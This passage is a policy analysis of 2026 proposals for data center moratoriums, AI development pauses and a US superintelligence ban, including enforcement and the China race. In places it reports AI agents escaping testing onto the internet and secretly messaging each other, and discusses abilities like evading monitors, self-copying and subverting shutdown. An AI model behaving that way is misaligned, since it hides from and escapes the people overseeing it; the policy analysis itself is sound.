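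The remark about the genie does not count against the bill, which would leave every existing model in service. The point about China is harder to answer. In *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China*, Kimball argued both that a moratorium would fail to slow AI and that it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Those claims are in some tension, but supporters of the pause face the reverse problem. A pause that barely slowed American AI would give China little and do little for safety, while one that slowed it a great deal would buy more time, which China could also use.

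When a reporter raised this at the March announcement, Sanders replied that Chinese scientists had the same fears and that the two countries' leaders should meet. An agreement between the two countries would largely answer Warner's objection, but the bill does not make the pause conditional on one.

In a February op-ed, *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (Liccardo, 2026), Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, had suggested instead that Congress speed up permits for companies that pay for their own grid improvements or build their own power supply. Warner's July package also included federal minimum standards for data centers, according to *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers* (Belmore, 2026). Either approach might protect people from higher electricity costs, but neither would slow AI, and Liccardo's might speed it up.

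Politicians in both parties had also welcomed data centers for the construction work and local tax revenue. Mark McManus, who leads a union of plumbers and pipefitters, said the only thing a moratorium does is kill "good-paying union jobs."

That argument helped stop a pause in Maine. In April 2026, the legislature voted to freeze permits for data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027, with almost every Democratic member in favor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill. In her letter, she called a moratorium "appropriate", according to Washington Examiner's *Mills vetoes Maine data center ban* (2026). But she wanted an exemption for a $550 million project in Jay, a town that had recently lost its paper mill. The developer promised up to 1,000 construction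 jobs and 150 permanent ones, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

At those numbers, each permanent job takes about $3.7 million of investment, which is a poor return if employment is the goal. Such a project may still be the best offer a town like Jay will get. The tax argument is weaker where a state has given up the revenue through tax breaks to attract the project. A national pause would prevent developers from moving to another state, a risk for any state that acts alone, but it would also put construction crews out of work across the country. Sanders's bill promises union jobs after the pause but includes no help for those crews while it lasts.

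### The local case and its spread in 2026

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, complained in December 2025 that Sanders would stop construction even where a state welcomed it and the data center produced its own electricity, Business Insider reported. The bill Sanders later wrote would do that. The local case for a pause is very different from the safety case. A data center in the desert that runs on its own solar plant and needs little water might bother nobody nearby, yet it could be used to train a dangerous model as well as any other. If a town blocks a project that then goes up in the next state, the town has solved its own problem, but AI development continues.

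Far more politicians were persuaded by the local case. Its most important success was in New York, where the Senate voted 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39 on June 4, 2026, to pass a one-year moratorium, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hochul, who had wanted to leave the matter to municipalities, issued a narrower executive order on July 14. She spoke of communities, the power grid, noise and water.

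New York's order requires the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for facilities that can draw 50 megawatts or more (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, 2026). This is narrower than the block on all new large data centers that Izaguirre (2026) reported in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. A project that needs only local permits may be able to go ahead. Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but under the order it lasts until the state finishes an environmental study that has no deadline. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for research, which suggests it was not meant to stop dangerous AI experiments.

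New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, about a seventeenth of Virginia's total. The order matters more for proposed data centers. New York had pending requests to connect more than 12,000 megawatts to the grid, more than Virginia had in operation, though developers often file requests for projects they never finish.

In Ohio, Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor, proposed a moratorium on data centers that fail to meet a few conditions, *Ohio governor candidate Amy Acton urges conditional moratorium on new data centers* (Ingles, 2026) reported in July. Within two weeks, every candidate in the race had proposed something similar, according to *All candidates for Ohio governor have this in common* (Trau, 2026). The Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, wanted data centers to provide free electricity to nearby families, among other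 requirements, according to *Ramaswamy, Acton take positions on data centers* (Morning Journal, 2026). A moratorium that lets a company build as soon as it meets the conditions is closer to a safeguard than a pause.

Before the November election, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates where they stood. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna had expressed any support for a data center pause. Khanna had changed position and now wanted one in the presidential battlegrounds of Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, arguing that communities there had data centers forced on them. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had begun attacking "irresponsible" data centers, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had revoked tax breaks for data centers. Axios called both moves stark reversals, but neither governor had backed a moratorium. Kelly's spokesperson said there should be no data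 centers in communities that don't want them.

Some Republicans went further than these Democrats. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, the party's nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause. In Congress, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

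Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, again linked the construction pause to AI safety in December, when she called for an immediate halt to data center construction and a pause on developing advanced models (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, December 7).

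## A pause on developing more advanced AI

Unlike a data center pause, a development pause would stop companies from training stronger models on the chips they already have. Sanders asked three companies to pause voluntarily in August 2026 and proposed a mandatory pause in September. Slotkin called for one in December. Anyone who proposes such a pause has to answer four questions:

1. Which work stops? Training a new, larger model clearly counts, but a company can also make an existing model much more capable by training it further.
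2. Who checks? A company could announce a pause and quietly keep training.
3. What ends the pause? It could end on a set date, when officials have written rules, or when researchers have shown that they can control the models.
4. What happens abroad? A US law can bind OpenAI but not DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company.

### Sanders's letter of August 2026

On August 10, Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose companies had all disclosed that their models had gotten into outside systems. Sanders (2026) also cited news that AI had helped create new viruses. He told them to "Pause AI development" and "Stop building machines that humans cannot control."

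The first demand, taken literally, would cover a better spam filter, while the second covers only machines that people can't control. An executive could answer the second by saying that the company's next model will be controllable. Sanders did not say who would check or when work could resume. He also left out Google and Elon Musk's xAI, so if all three companies had complied, two of their main American rivals could have continued their work.

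Sanders had a stronger point when he quoted the companies' own promises to pause if the risks became too great, and wrote that "that moment is here." Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, if its safety procedures could not keep up. In 2025 Meta said it would stop development if a model reached a "critical risk threshold" and it could not reduce the danger. OpenAI promised that year to "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until strong safeguards were in place.

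The promises left the companies a lot of discretion. Anthropic could keep such a promise by delaying a release while it continued training, and Meta had to stop only if it could find no way to reduce the risk. Each company would also judge for itself whether a model had reached the threshold. The summer's escapes are good evidence that the companies' controls failed, but they don't establish that any model had reached its developer's threshold. This makes a better case for a law than for accusing the companies of breaking their promises.

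Altman announced a temporary pause in some of OpenAI's training that month, Axios reported. OpenAI chose which training to pause and could resume it at any time. Sanders had warned that senators would act if the companies did not, and 24 days after his letter he announced a bill.

### The pause clause of September 2026

In a September 3 announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office promised a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models.

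*Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) bases its case mainly on the OpenAI incident. By Sanders's account, more than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and none of them told a human. His office said the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. This happened during testing, which explains why he wanted to stop development rather than just regulate releases.

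The one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released does not define "advanced". Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The term would be difficult to define. If Congress used California's threshold of 10^26 operations, a company could use better methods to train a very capable model with 9 × 10^25. If Congress defined advanced AI by what a model can do, a company might not know that it had broken the law until it had finished training.

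The new agency would monitor frontier systems, but it would not exist when the pause began, and the pause would end soon after the agency was ready to work. Until then, the government would have to rely largely on the threat of punishment. Individuals who violated the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution. Those penalties would frighten most executives, but prosecutors would still need to find out about a violation, perhaps from an employee, because they don't have inspectors in AI laboratories.

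The pause could end once officials had rules and a way to apply them, even if no one had learned to control the models. Setting these up could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security, the newest cabinet department, took in most of its agencies about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but those agencies already had staff and rules. An AI department would have to hire most of its experts, and federal rules often take more than a year to write.

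The president could strongly influence the length of the pause, either prolonging it by delaying the nomination of a secretary or shortening it by appointing someone who would quickly issue weak rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The effect of these requirements would depend heavily on how strict the department's reviews were.

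The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would not wait for other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it doesn't address the concern about other countries.

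### Slotkin's plan of December 2026

Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China. She presented the pause as a matter of national security, Popli reported on December 7.

Slotkin's proposal in March was much narrower. Her AI Guardrails Act dealt only with the Defense Department, according to the Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). It would ban the department from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization, spying on Americans with AI, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons. At the time, she also said the United States had to win the AI race against China. Nine months later, she wanted American companies to stop building their most powerful models, at least temporarily.

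The three halts in her plan support each other. If companies stopped training advanced models for a year but kept building data centers and doubled their computing power, they could immediately train a model with twice as much computation as before when the pause ended. Regulators would then face a bigger jump in capability than they were used to. Pausing construction too would prevent much of that jump. The halt on chip sales would be meant to keep China from catching up during the pause.

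The plan also included an AI Bill of Rights, an oversight agency and a joint committee of Congress, according to McNamara (2026), in *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*. An agency could employ the inspectors that a pause needs, but it would take time to set up. Slotkin (2026), in *Now is the moment for action*, wanted guardrails "Now. Not in a year or two." If the pause began at once, it would have the same early gap in enforcement as Sanders and Casar's.

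Slotkin compared AI with nuclear power, a dangerous technology on which she said the country had put "left and right limits". The comparison suggests that she wanted development to resume under supervision rather than be permanently banned, since the United States built about a hundred nuclear reactors under supervision.

### The presidential candidates and "then what?"

In August 2026, Axios surveyed nearly 20 possible presidential candidates about data centers. It also asked whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and whether regulation could cost the United States the AI race. None endorsed the halt, and only one answered directly. About half did not reply, including former Vice President Kamala Harris, Newsom and former Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg.

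The wording may explain some of the silence, since a candidate would seem to favor uncontrollable machines by saying no and would endorse a halt with no stated limits by saying yes. Hardly anyone criticized Sanders either. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff mentioned her data center bill and declined to comment on stopping the technology. Khanna said AI should follow the principles in Pope Leo's encyclical on the subject. Murphy's office pointed to an essay he wrote in 2025.

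Emanuel came closest to objecting when he asked, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He proposed faster permits and a requirement that large technology companies pay for improvements to the power system, neither of which would help anyone control an AI model.

Sanders and Casar would use the pause to set up a regulator. That makes sense if the main problem is that nobody in government has the staff and authority to review frontier models. But if the main problem is that researchers don't know how to control the models, rules can't solve it, and researchers need the time to work on it. They would have plenty to study in existing models, some of which have already escaped their tests. However, some of their solutions might fail on stronger models, and they couldn't build those models during the pause to find out.

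A pause on AI development might be harder to end than the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. US regulators grounded the plane in March 2019 after two crashes and let it fly again 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software that contributed to both. Investigators could tell Boeing what to fix, but AI developers would begin a pause without such a clear diagnosis. If the pause ended only when they could control their models, it might last for many years. A set end date would avoid that, but the date might arrive with the problems unsolved. Congress could combine the two approaches by setting a date on which it had to review the evidence and vote on an extension.

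Even a pause in which researchers learned little would delay the danger. That delay matters much more to someone who thinks the next model might escape for good than to someone who thinks today's methods will keep improving as companies build stronger models. Emanuel's question is hardest for supporters who want a short pause but believe control is very far off.

### The race with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, gave the most common objection on September 13, 2026. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said, according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Some Democrats made similar arguments, including Warner, who had used one against the data center pause in March. The full argument has three steps:

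1. If the United States paused, China would continue.
2. China would then overtake the United States.
3. That would be worse than the risks of continuing.

Murphy had attacked an earlier version of this argument in a 2025 essay, when the industry was using it against regulation in general. He wrote the essay after a trip to Silicon Valley that March, during which companies and investors told him that everything was worth it to beat China, Axios reported. He called the claim that regulation would lose the race with China a "fraud", and complained that executives who had told him in his office that they welcomed regulation backed away from it after Trump returned to power.

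Sen. Chris Murphy wrote that he still wanted to beat China to advanced AI, but "not at any cost." He argued that China had introduced some of the world's earliest AI rules between 2021 and 2023 and had still produced DeepSeek's leading model. China's record is good evidence that a country can regulate AI and keep making progress, but China never paused development, so its record is poor evidence that a country can stop for a year and stay ahead.

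He also argued that profit was the only value guiding the industry. A profit motive is a reason to check what executives say about China, but their argument could still be correct. By autumn 2026, some of the same executives were asking for a slower pace, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to sell more AI sooner.

China would probably keep developing more advanced AI if the United States paused without an agreement. Its rules had not stopped its companies from building stronger models, and an American pause would give them a chance to catch up. It is less certain what China would do in return for an American commitment, and Democrats wanted to find out. Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with President Xi Jinping on the development, testing and use of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump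 To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Khanna called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", a much smaller request than a joint pause.

Trump was also an obstacle to a pause. That week he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described AI as a race that one side would win. Nobody can assume that China would refuse a pause while the American president is unwilling to propose one.

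Trump also said the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, a short pause would be less risky than Johnson suggested. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep up their current pace, a three-month American pause would halve the gap, while a one-year pause would put China six months ahead. At half that pace, China would need the full year to catch up.

An American pause might well slow Chinese AI development, because Chinese companies learn from American models as well as compete with them. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy.

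Computing power is the other major limit. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch found that China had plenty of energy, but that Huawei made far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia and that Huawei's best chips were less energy-efficient.

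The figure compares two sites, not two countries, and a Chinese company could spread its training over several sites or rent machines abroad. It's also less reassuring during a pause, because American computers don't keep America ahead if nobody may use them to train stronger models. The important question then is whether China has enough chips to pass the point where the Americans stopped. A smaller supply would slow China down but might not stop it.

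This is why Democrats who wanted a pause also wanted chip export controls. Slotkin would stop sales of powerful chips to China, and Sanders and Casar listed export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad. Such controls work gradually, since China would keep the chips it already had, and they would give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reported DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models. Answering users is easier than training a frontier model, but using Huawei chips for it frees other chips for training.

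Export controls could also make an agreement harder to reach, since China may see them as an attempt to keep it weak. But American negotiators could offer to relax them in exchange for concessions.

Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one depends mainly on whether people can control the most advanced AI. If they can, the first country to have it may gain a large military and economic advantage, and Americans have good reason to care which country that is. If nobody can control it, being first is no advantage. Sanders wrote that a superintelligent AI that escaped would be "humanity's problem", not an American or a Chinese one.

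His point weakens the case for racing, but it does not show that the United States should pause alone. If China built an uncontrollable system, Americans would suffer whether or not the United States had paused. A pause by the leading country would still gain time, since the others would need months or years to catch up.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on a person's values, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a one-year pause would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8% but raise the chance of Chinese dominance from 20% to 40%. The pause would raise the second risk by ten times as much as it lowered the first, so it would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than ten times as bad as Chinese dominance. Someone who is thinking of human extinction will probably say that it is, but someone who is thinking of a cyberattack that shuts down banks for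 a week will not.

Murphy worried about a third outcome, in which AI did what its makers wanted and still ruined the country by destroying jobs. He wrote that China could win "because we destroy ourselves along the race route". That danger is a clearer reason for strong labor policy than for a halt, which would only postpone the job losses.

### The executives' slower pace

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Trump and Congress did not rush to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Sanders quoted such warnings to support a pause, but most of the executives' proposals would let training continue.

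In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait addresses the fear that AI will improve itself faster than people can check the results.

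The Sanders–Casar clause would stop all advanced development until the government was ready. Amodei's plan would require a delay between generations of models but otherwise let development continue unless officials found a reason to block a particular training run. His plan would give up less if the danger turned out to be small, but it would protect less if the danger were already present, because companies would keep training models they might not know how to control, and evaluators would have to recognize a dangerous run in time.

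Anthropic tried a small pause on its own by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's ‘We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2’*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Competitors kept working, and so did Anthropic's own researchers on a smaller scale. The estimate suggests that voluntary restraint by one company has little effect on the field, which is an argument for a law that covers all AI companies.

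Amodei said he would be open to a full pause if it was verifiable and "truly global", including China, but thought that unlikely, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In the meantime, he wanted democracies to regulate the pace at home. He also wanted them to control chip exports, crack down on distillation and protect laboratories from theft, to slow China enough "that we can afford the pacing in democracies".

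He and Slotkin agreed on chips, but she would pause immediately and he would wait for China. His condition avoids the risk that a rival exploits an American pause, but it lets any country with a serious AI program prevent a pause by refusing to join. His support for a full pause will probably never have any practical effect if Amodei is right that a global agreement is unlikely.

### Checking a pause and having the power to order one

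Even if a pause is justified, officials still need a way to tell whether developers have stopped and the authority to make them stop.

Cappelletti reported that Sanders compared the task to nuclear arms control, noting that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Under that 1987 treaty, both countries gave up the same classes of missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. The precedent fits Amodei's condition better than it fits a pause that the United States begins alone.

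Other Cold War examples show that going first can succeed or fail. In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, and within two months the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985, Reagan did not follow, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987.

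In both cases, foreign instruments could detect a nuclear explosion, but AI training leaves no such signal. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for weeks, but so does a popular chatbot. An observer could not tell them apart by measuring a data center's power use. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their records, and each country would worry that the other's inspectors had come to steal secrets.

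One practical advantage of Krueger's proposal to target chips is that they are easier to count than training runs. If officials knew where the most powerful chips were, they would know which sites to inspect, but they would still have to find out what the chips were doing. A developer might describe a long run as routine maintenance of an old model when it was training the model to do AI research.

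Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether a legal mechanism existed for an industry-wide federal pause. Export controls were the closest measure the government had used. In June 2026, they led Anthropic to take two models offline, but the order restricted who could use the models and did not stop the company from training new ones.

Congress could supply the missing authority. It already requires companies to get approval before they sell a new drug or operate a nuclear reactor, and it has broad power over interstate commerce. Companies could still sue, for example by demanding compensation for idle equipment or by arguing that writing software is protected speech. Sanders had declared a national emergency over AI by December 2026, but a senator's declaration has no legal force. A president can formally declare an emergency but would still need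 a law that allowed the specific action.

Even with a clear law, inspectors would need a way to tell whether OpenAI was carrying out a forbidden training run or answering customers. Perfect monitoring would not be enough with China, because American officials could detect a violation but would have no power to stop it. They could respond by tightening export controls or ending the American pause, so an agreement would have to make both countries expect to lose more by cheating than they could gain.

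## A ban on superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill would let companies resume advanced development after the pause but would permanently ban anyone from building superintelligence. Almost a year earlier, prominent people from both parties had called for a ban that could be lifted if certain conditions were met.

### The 2025 statement

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Hundreds of scientists, former officials and celebrities signed the statement.

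Neither condition has a numerical threshold. Even if nine in ten researchers agreed that a project had a 2% chance of ending in disaster, people could still disagree about whether 2% is safe. Public buy-in could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress. This vagueness is acceptable in a petition, but a law would have to specify who decides whether the conditions have been met.

Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser and later ran Joe Biden's Domestic Policy Council, signed the statement. So did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

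No prominent Democrat then in office appears to have done so. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez cited the statement in their data center bill the following March, but in September 2026 Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

### From a summary to a House bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Sanders had introduced it that day, but the sponsors had published only a summary. They released the text on September 23, when it still had no bill number, according to Roll Call. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) links to the House version, which was numbered H.R. 10538 by November 11. The House numbers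 a bill when a member formally introduces it, so the House version had been introduced by then.

Wilkins named Ocasio-Cortez as another of its main backers. After the election, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wanted a superintelligence ban and a pause at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

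The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the summary and the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill covers systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 testing bill used a third definition, summarized in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

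| Document | How capable the AI must be | Range of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Testing bill, September 2025 | Matches or exceeds humans, works alone for long periods and might modify itself to escape control | Most domains |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders–Casar summary, September 3, 2026 | Matches or exceeds humans | A broad range of domains or tasks |
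| Sanders–Casar text, September 23, 2026, as Stan describes it | Beats humans | Most domains or tasks |

Both Sanders–Casar versions also ban any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, even if it is less capable than humans in most respects.

Sanders used a narrower definition when he announced the bill on X. He described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", Axios reported. The bill's definition does not require a system to be beyond control, so it would also ban a superintelligence that always obeyed its operators. The best justification for the wider ban is that nobody can yet verify such obedience.

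### The department, its powers and the penalties

The ban described in the September 3 summary would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence. It is unclear whether that includes the Pentagon or the NSA, because courts usually presume that "person" in a federal law excludes the federal government, though "entity" might change that. A ban that allowed a secret military project would leave out one of the most likely places where someone might build superintelligence.

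A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, with advice from a board of outside experts. The department would monitor frontier systems from development to retirement. Companies would have to give its secretary complete access to their computer systems and data centers, according to Wilkins.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI. Stan reported that the sponsors count a system as advanced if it took at least 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The cluster of 25,000 chips described earlier could perform that many operations in less than 12 days, at a cost of about $14 million if the chips rented for $2 an hour each. The requirement would therefore apply to companies far smaller than OpenAI. The secretary could adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

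The sponsors have given different accounts of how the bill would treat dangerous abilities short of superintelligence. Under the September 3 summary, the department would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the same day that the bill would ban systems with those abilities. Later that month, Casar described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", Roll Call reported. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, however, called self-modification a warning sign to watch for.

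Almost any modern chatbot can deceive people, for example by bluffing in poker or writing a convincing excuse for missing work at a user's request. If the bill banned every system with this ability, it would ban much of the AI already on sale. Treating the ability as a warning sign that calls for a closer look is sensible.

If someone built a superintelligence despite the ban, the department would supervise its destruction. This would mean deleting every copy of the model's weights, including backups and any copy that an employee or a thief had taken. When South Africa gave up its six nuclear weapons, inspectors could check how much uranium it had made against how much was left, but deleting a model leaves no comparable material to measure. The company's researchers would also still know how they had built the model, so the department would need to monitor their chips and their next project.

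Employees who broke the law could face ten-year bans from working in the industry as well as prison terms of up to 20 years, Wilkins reported. MeriTalk described the "corporate death penalty" as forced dissolution and the loss of a company's charter. Losing the right to build AI might be almost as bad as dissolution for a company that does little else. Dissolving Google would also end its search engine, email service and maps, which would punish many people who had nothing to do with the violation.

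### Whether the models of late 2026 already qualify

The phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance" does not specify which humans. If the standard is an average adult, the best models of late 2026 almost certainly meet it. They translate dozens of languages, write working software and explain tax rules, and few people can do all three.

AI systems do well in some fields even compared with experts. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

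The same generation of models still makes mistakes that a child might not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had already gotten wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

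These mistakes would keep a model from meeting the 2025 statement's definition, which requires it to outperform everyone at essentially everything. They would not necessarily exempt it under the September 3 wording, because a model can misread a simple picture and still match people across a broad range of tasks.

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, or roughly human-level AI. If the bill's ban covers AI that only matches human abilities, it might apply to a model like the one Brockman described.

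The September 23 wording sets a higher threshold, but someone still has to count the domains. Suppose the department lists 100 tasks. A model that beats experts at 45 of them, including hacking, virology and AI research, would be legal, while one that beats experts at 55 harmless tasks, such as translation and bookkeeping, would be illegal. The department could also change the result by splitting mathematics into 20 separate tasks. Counting domains measures how broad a system's abilities are, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is.

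The sponsors evidently do not want to outlaw ChatGPT, but a judge would have to apply the bill's text. Courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. Congress could reduce the problem by saying whether it means the average person or the best expert, and by requiring the department to publish a list of tests before the penalties take effect.

The September 3 definition also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level. A developer might release a model that falls short of that level but reaches it when a customer connects it to better tools. The developer could not have tested every combination before release. Without this clause, though, a company could avoid the ban by releasing a superintelligence with one part missing.

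### Establishing that a system could disempower humanity

The disempowerment test comes closer to what the sponsors fear. It would cover a system that could seize control of governments even if it was poor at poetry and bookkeeping. But nobody can run the test conclusively, because a system would have to disempower people to pass it.

The department would have to test the relevant abilities separately. It could measure whether a model can break into secure networks, copy itself, persuade people to act against their interests, stay hidden from monitors and carry out a plan over several months. Experts would then have to judge whether these abilities together would enable the model to overthrow a government.

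That judgment depends on the rest of the world as well as on the model. A system might be harmless with 100 copies running and dangerous with a million. It might be able to shut down a country's power grid this year but not next year, after the utilities fix their software. A system that was legal when a company built it could therefore become illegal, with no change to its weights, because the company bought chips to run more copies.

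A hypothetical example shows why the quality of the tests matters so much. Suppose the department examines 1,000 models over the years, 10 of which could disempower humanity. If its tests catch 90% of the dangerous models but also flag 5% of the others, it would flag 9 dangerous models, miss one, and flag about 50 harmless ones. A flagged model would have roughly a 15% chance of being dangerous.

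A 15% chance of losing control of the country is more than enough reason to stop a project, but it is far too low to justify sending anyone to prison, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The bill would work better if it let the department order a halt on reasonable suspicion and reserved prison for people who knowingly defy the order or hide what they are building.

Another Democratic proposal, from Representative Brad Sherman of California, would fund some of the missing science through research grants and a threat assessment program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. Sherman is especially worried that AI could become self-aware and develop its own ambitions. But a department enforcing the ban would mostly need to know what a system can do, since a system without self-awareness or ambitions could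 still carry out a plan.

### Why permanent rather than conditional

The case for any ban begins with the claim that superintelligence could cause an irreversible disaster. Narativ reported that Casar aims never to reach the point where machines "go beyond humans' ability to shut them down". If that happened, a government could not learn from its mistake and regulate better next time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The paper proposes postponing superintelligence until researchers have found and applied proper protections, which could take decades. The extinction argument does not by itself favor a permanent ban over a conditional one, because people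 who accept it can still expect better techniques to be developed.

A supporter of a permanent ban must therefore also argue that no evidence could ever justify the risk. Researchers can study weaker systems, but a superintelligence may behave differently because it is more capable, and it may detect that they are testing it. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build one soon. But the claim that no future research could ever provide enough evidence is much harder to defend, since researchers have been studying how to control AI models for only a few years.

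A better argument for a permanent ban is that companies could influence the decision about whether the conditions had been met. A company that expected to earn trillions from superintelligence would have a strong incentive to fund reassuring research, and many of the scientists best able to judge that research would work for such companies. To lift a permanent ban, the company would need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, rather than just the approval of an advisory board or a cabinet secretary. Companies can lobby Congress too, but it is harder to win a public vote quietly than to obtain a favorable finding from an agency.

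The last step in the argument for a ban is that people can get most of what they want from AI without superintelligence. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system for which two of its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts the shapes of proteins and can do almost nothing else. But the models that prove theorems are general-purpose, and a model able to run a whole cancer research program might have to be good at most of what scientists do. The closer the most valuable systems are to superintelligence, the more of AI's benefits a ban would rule out.

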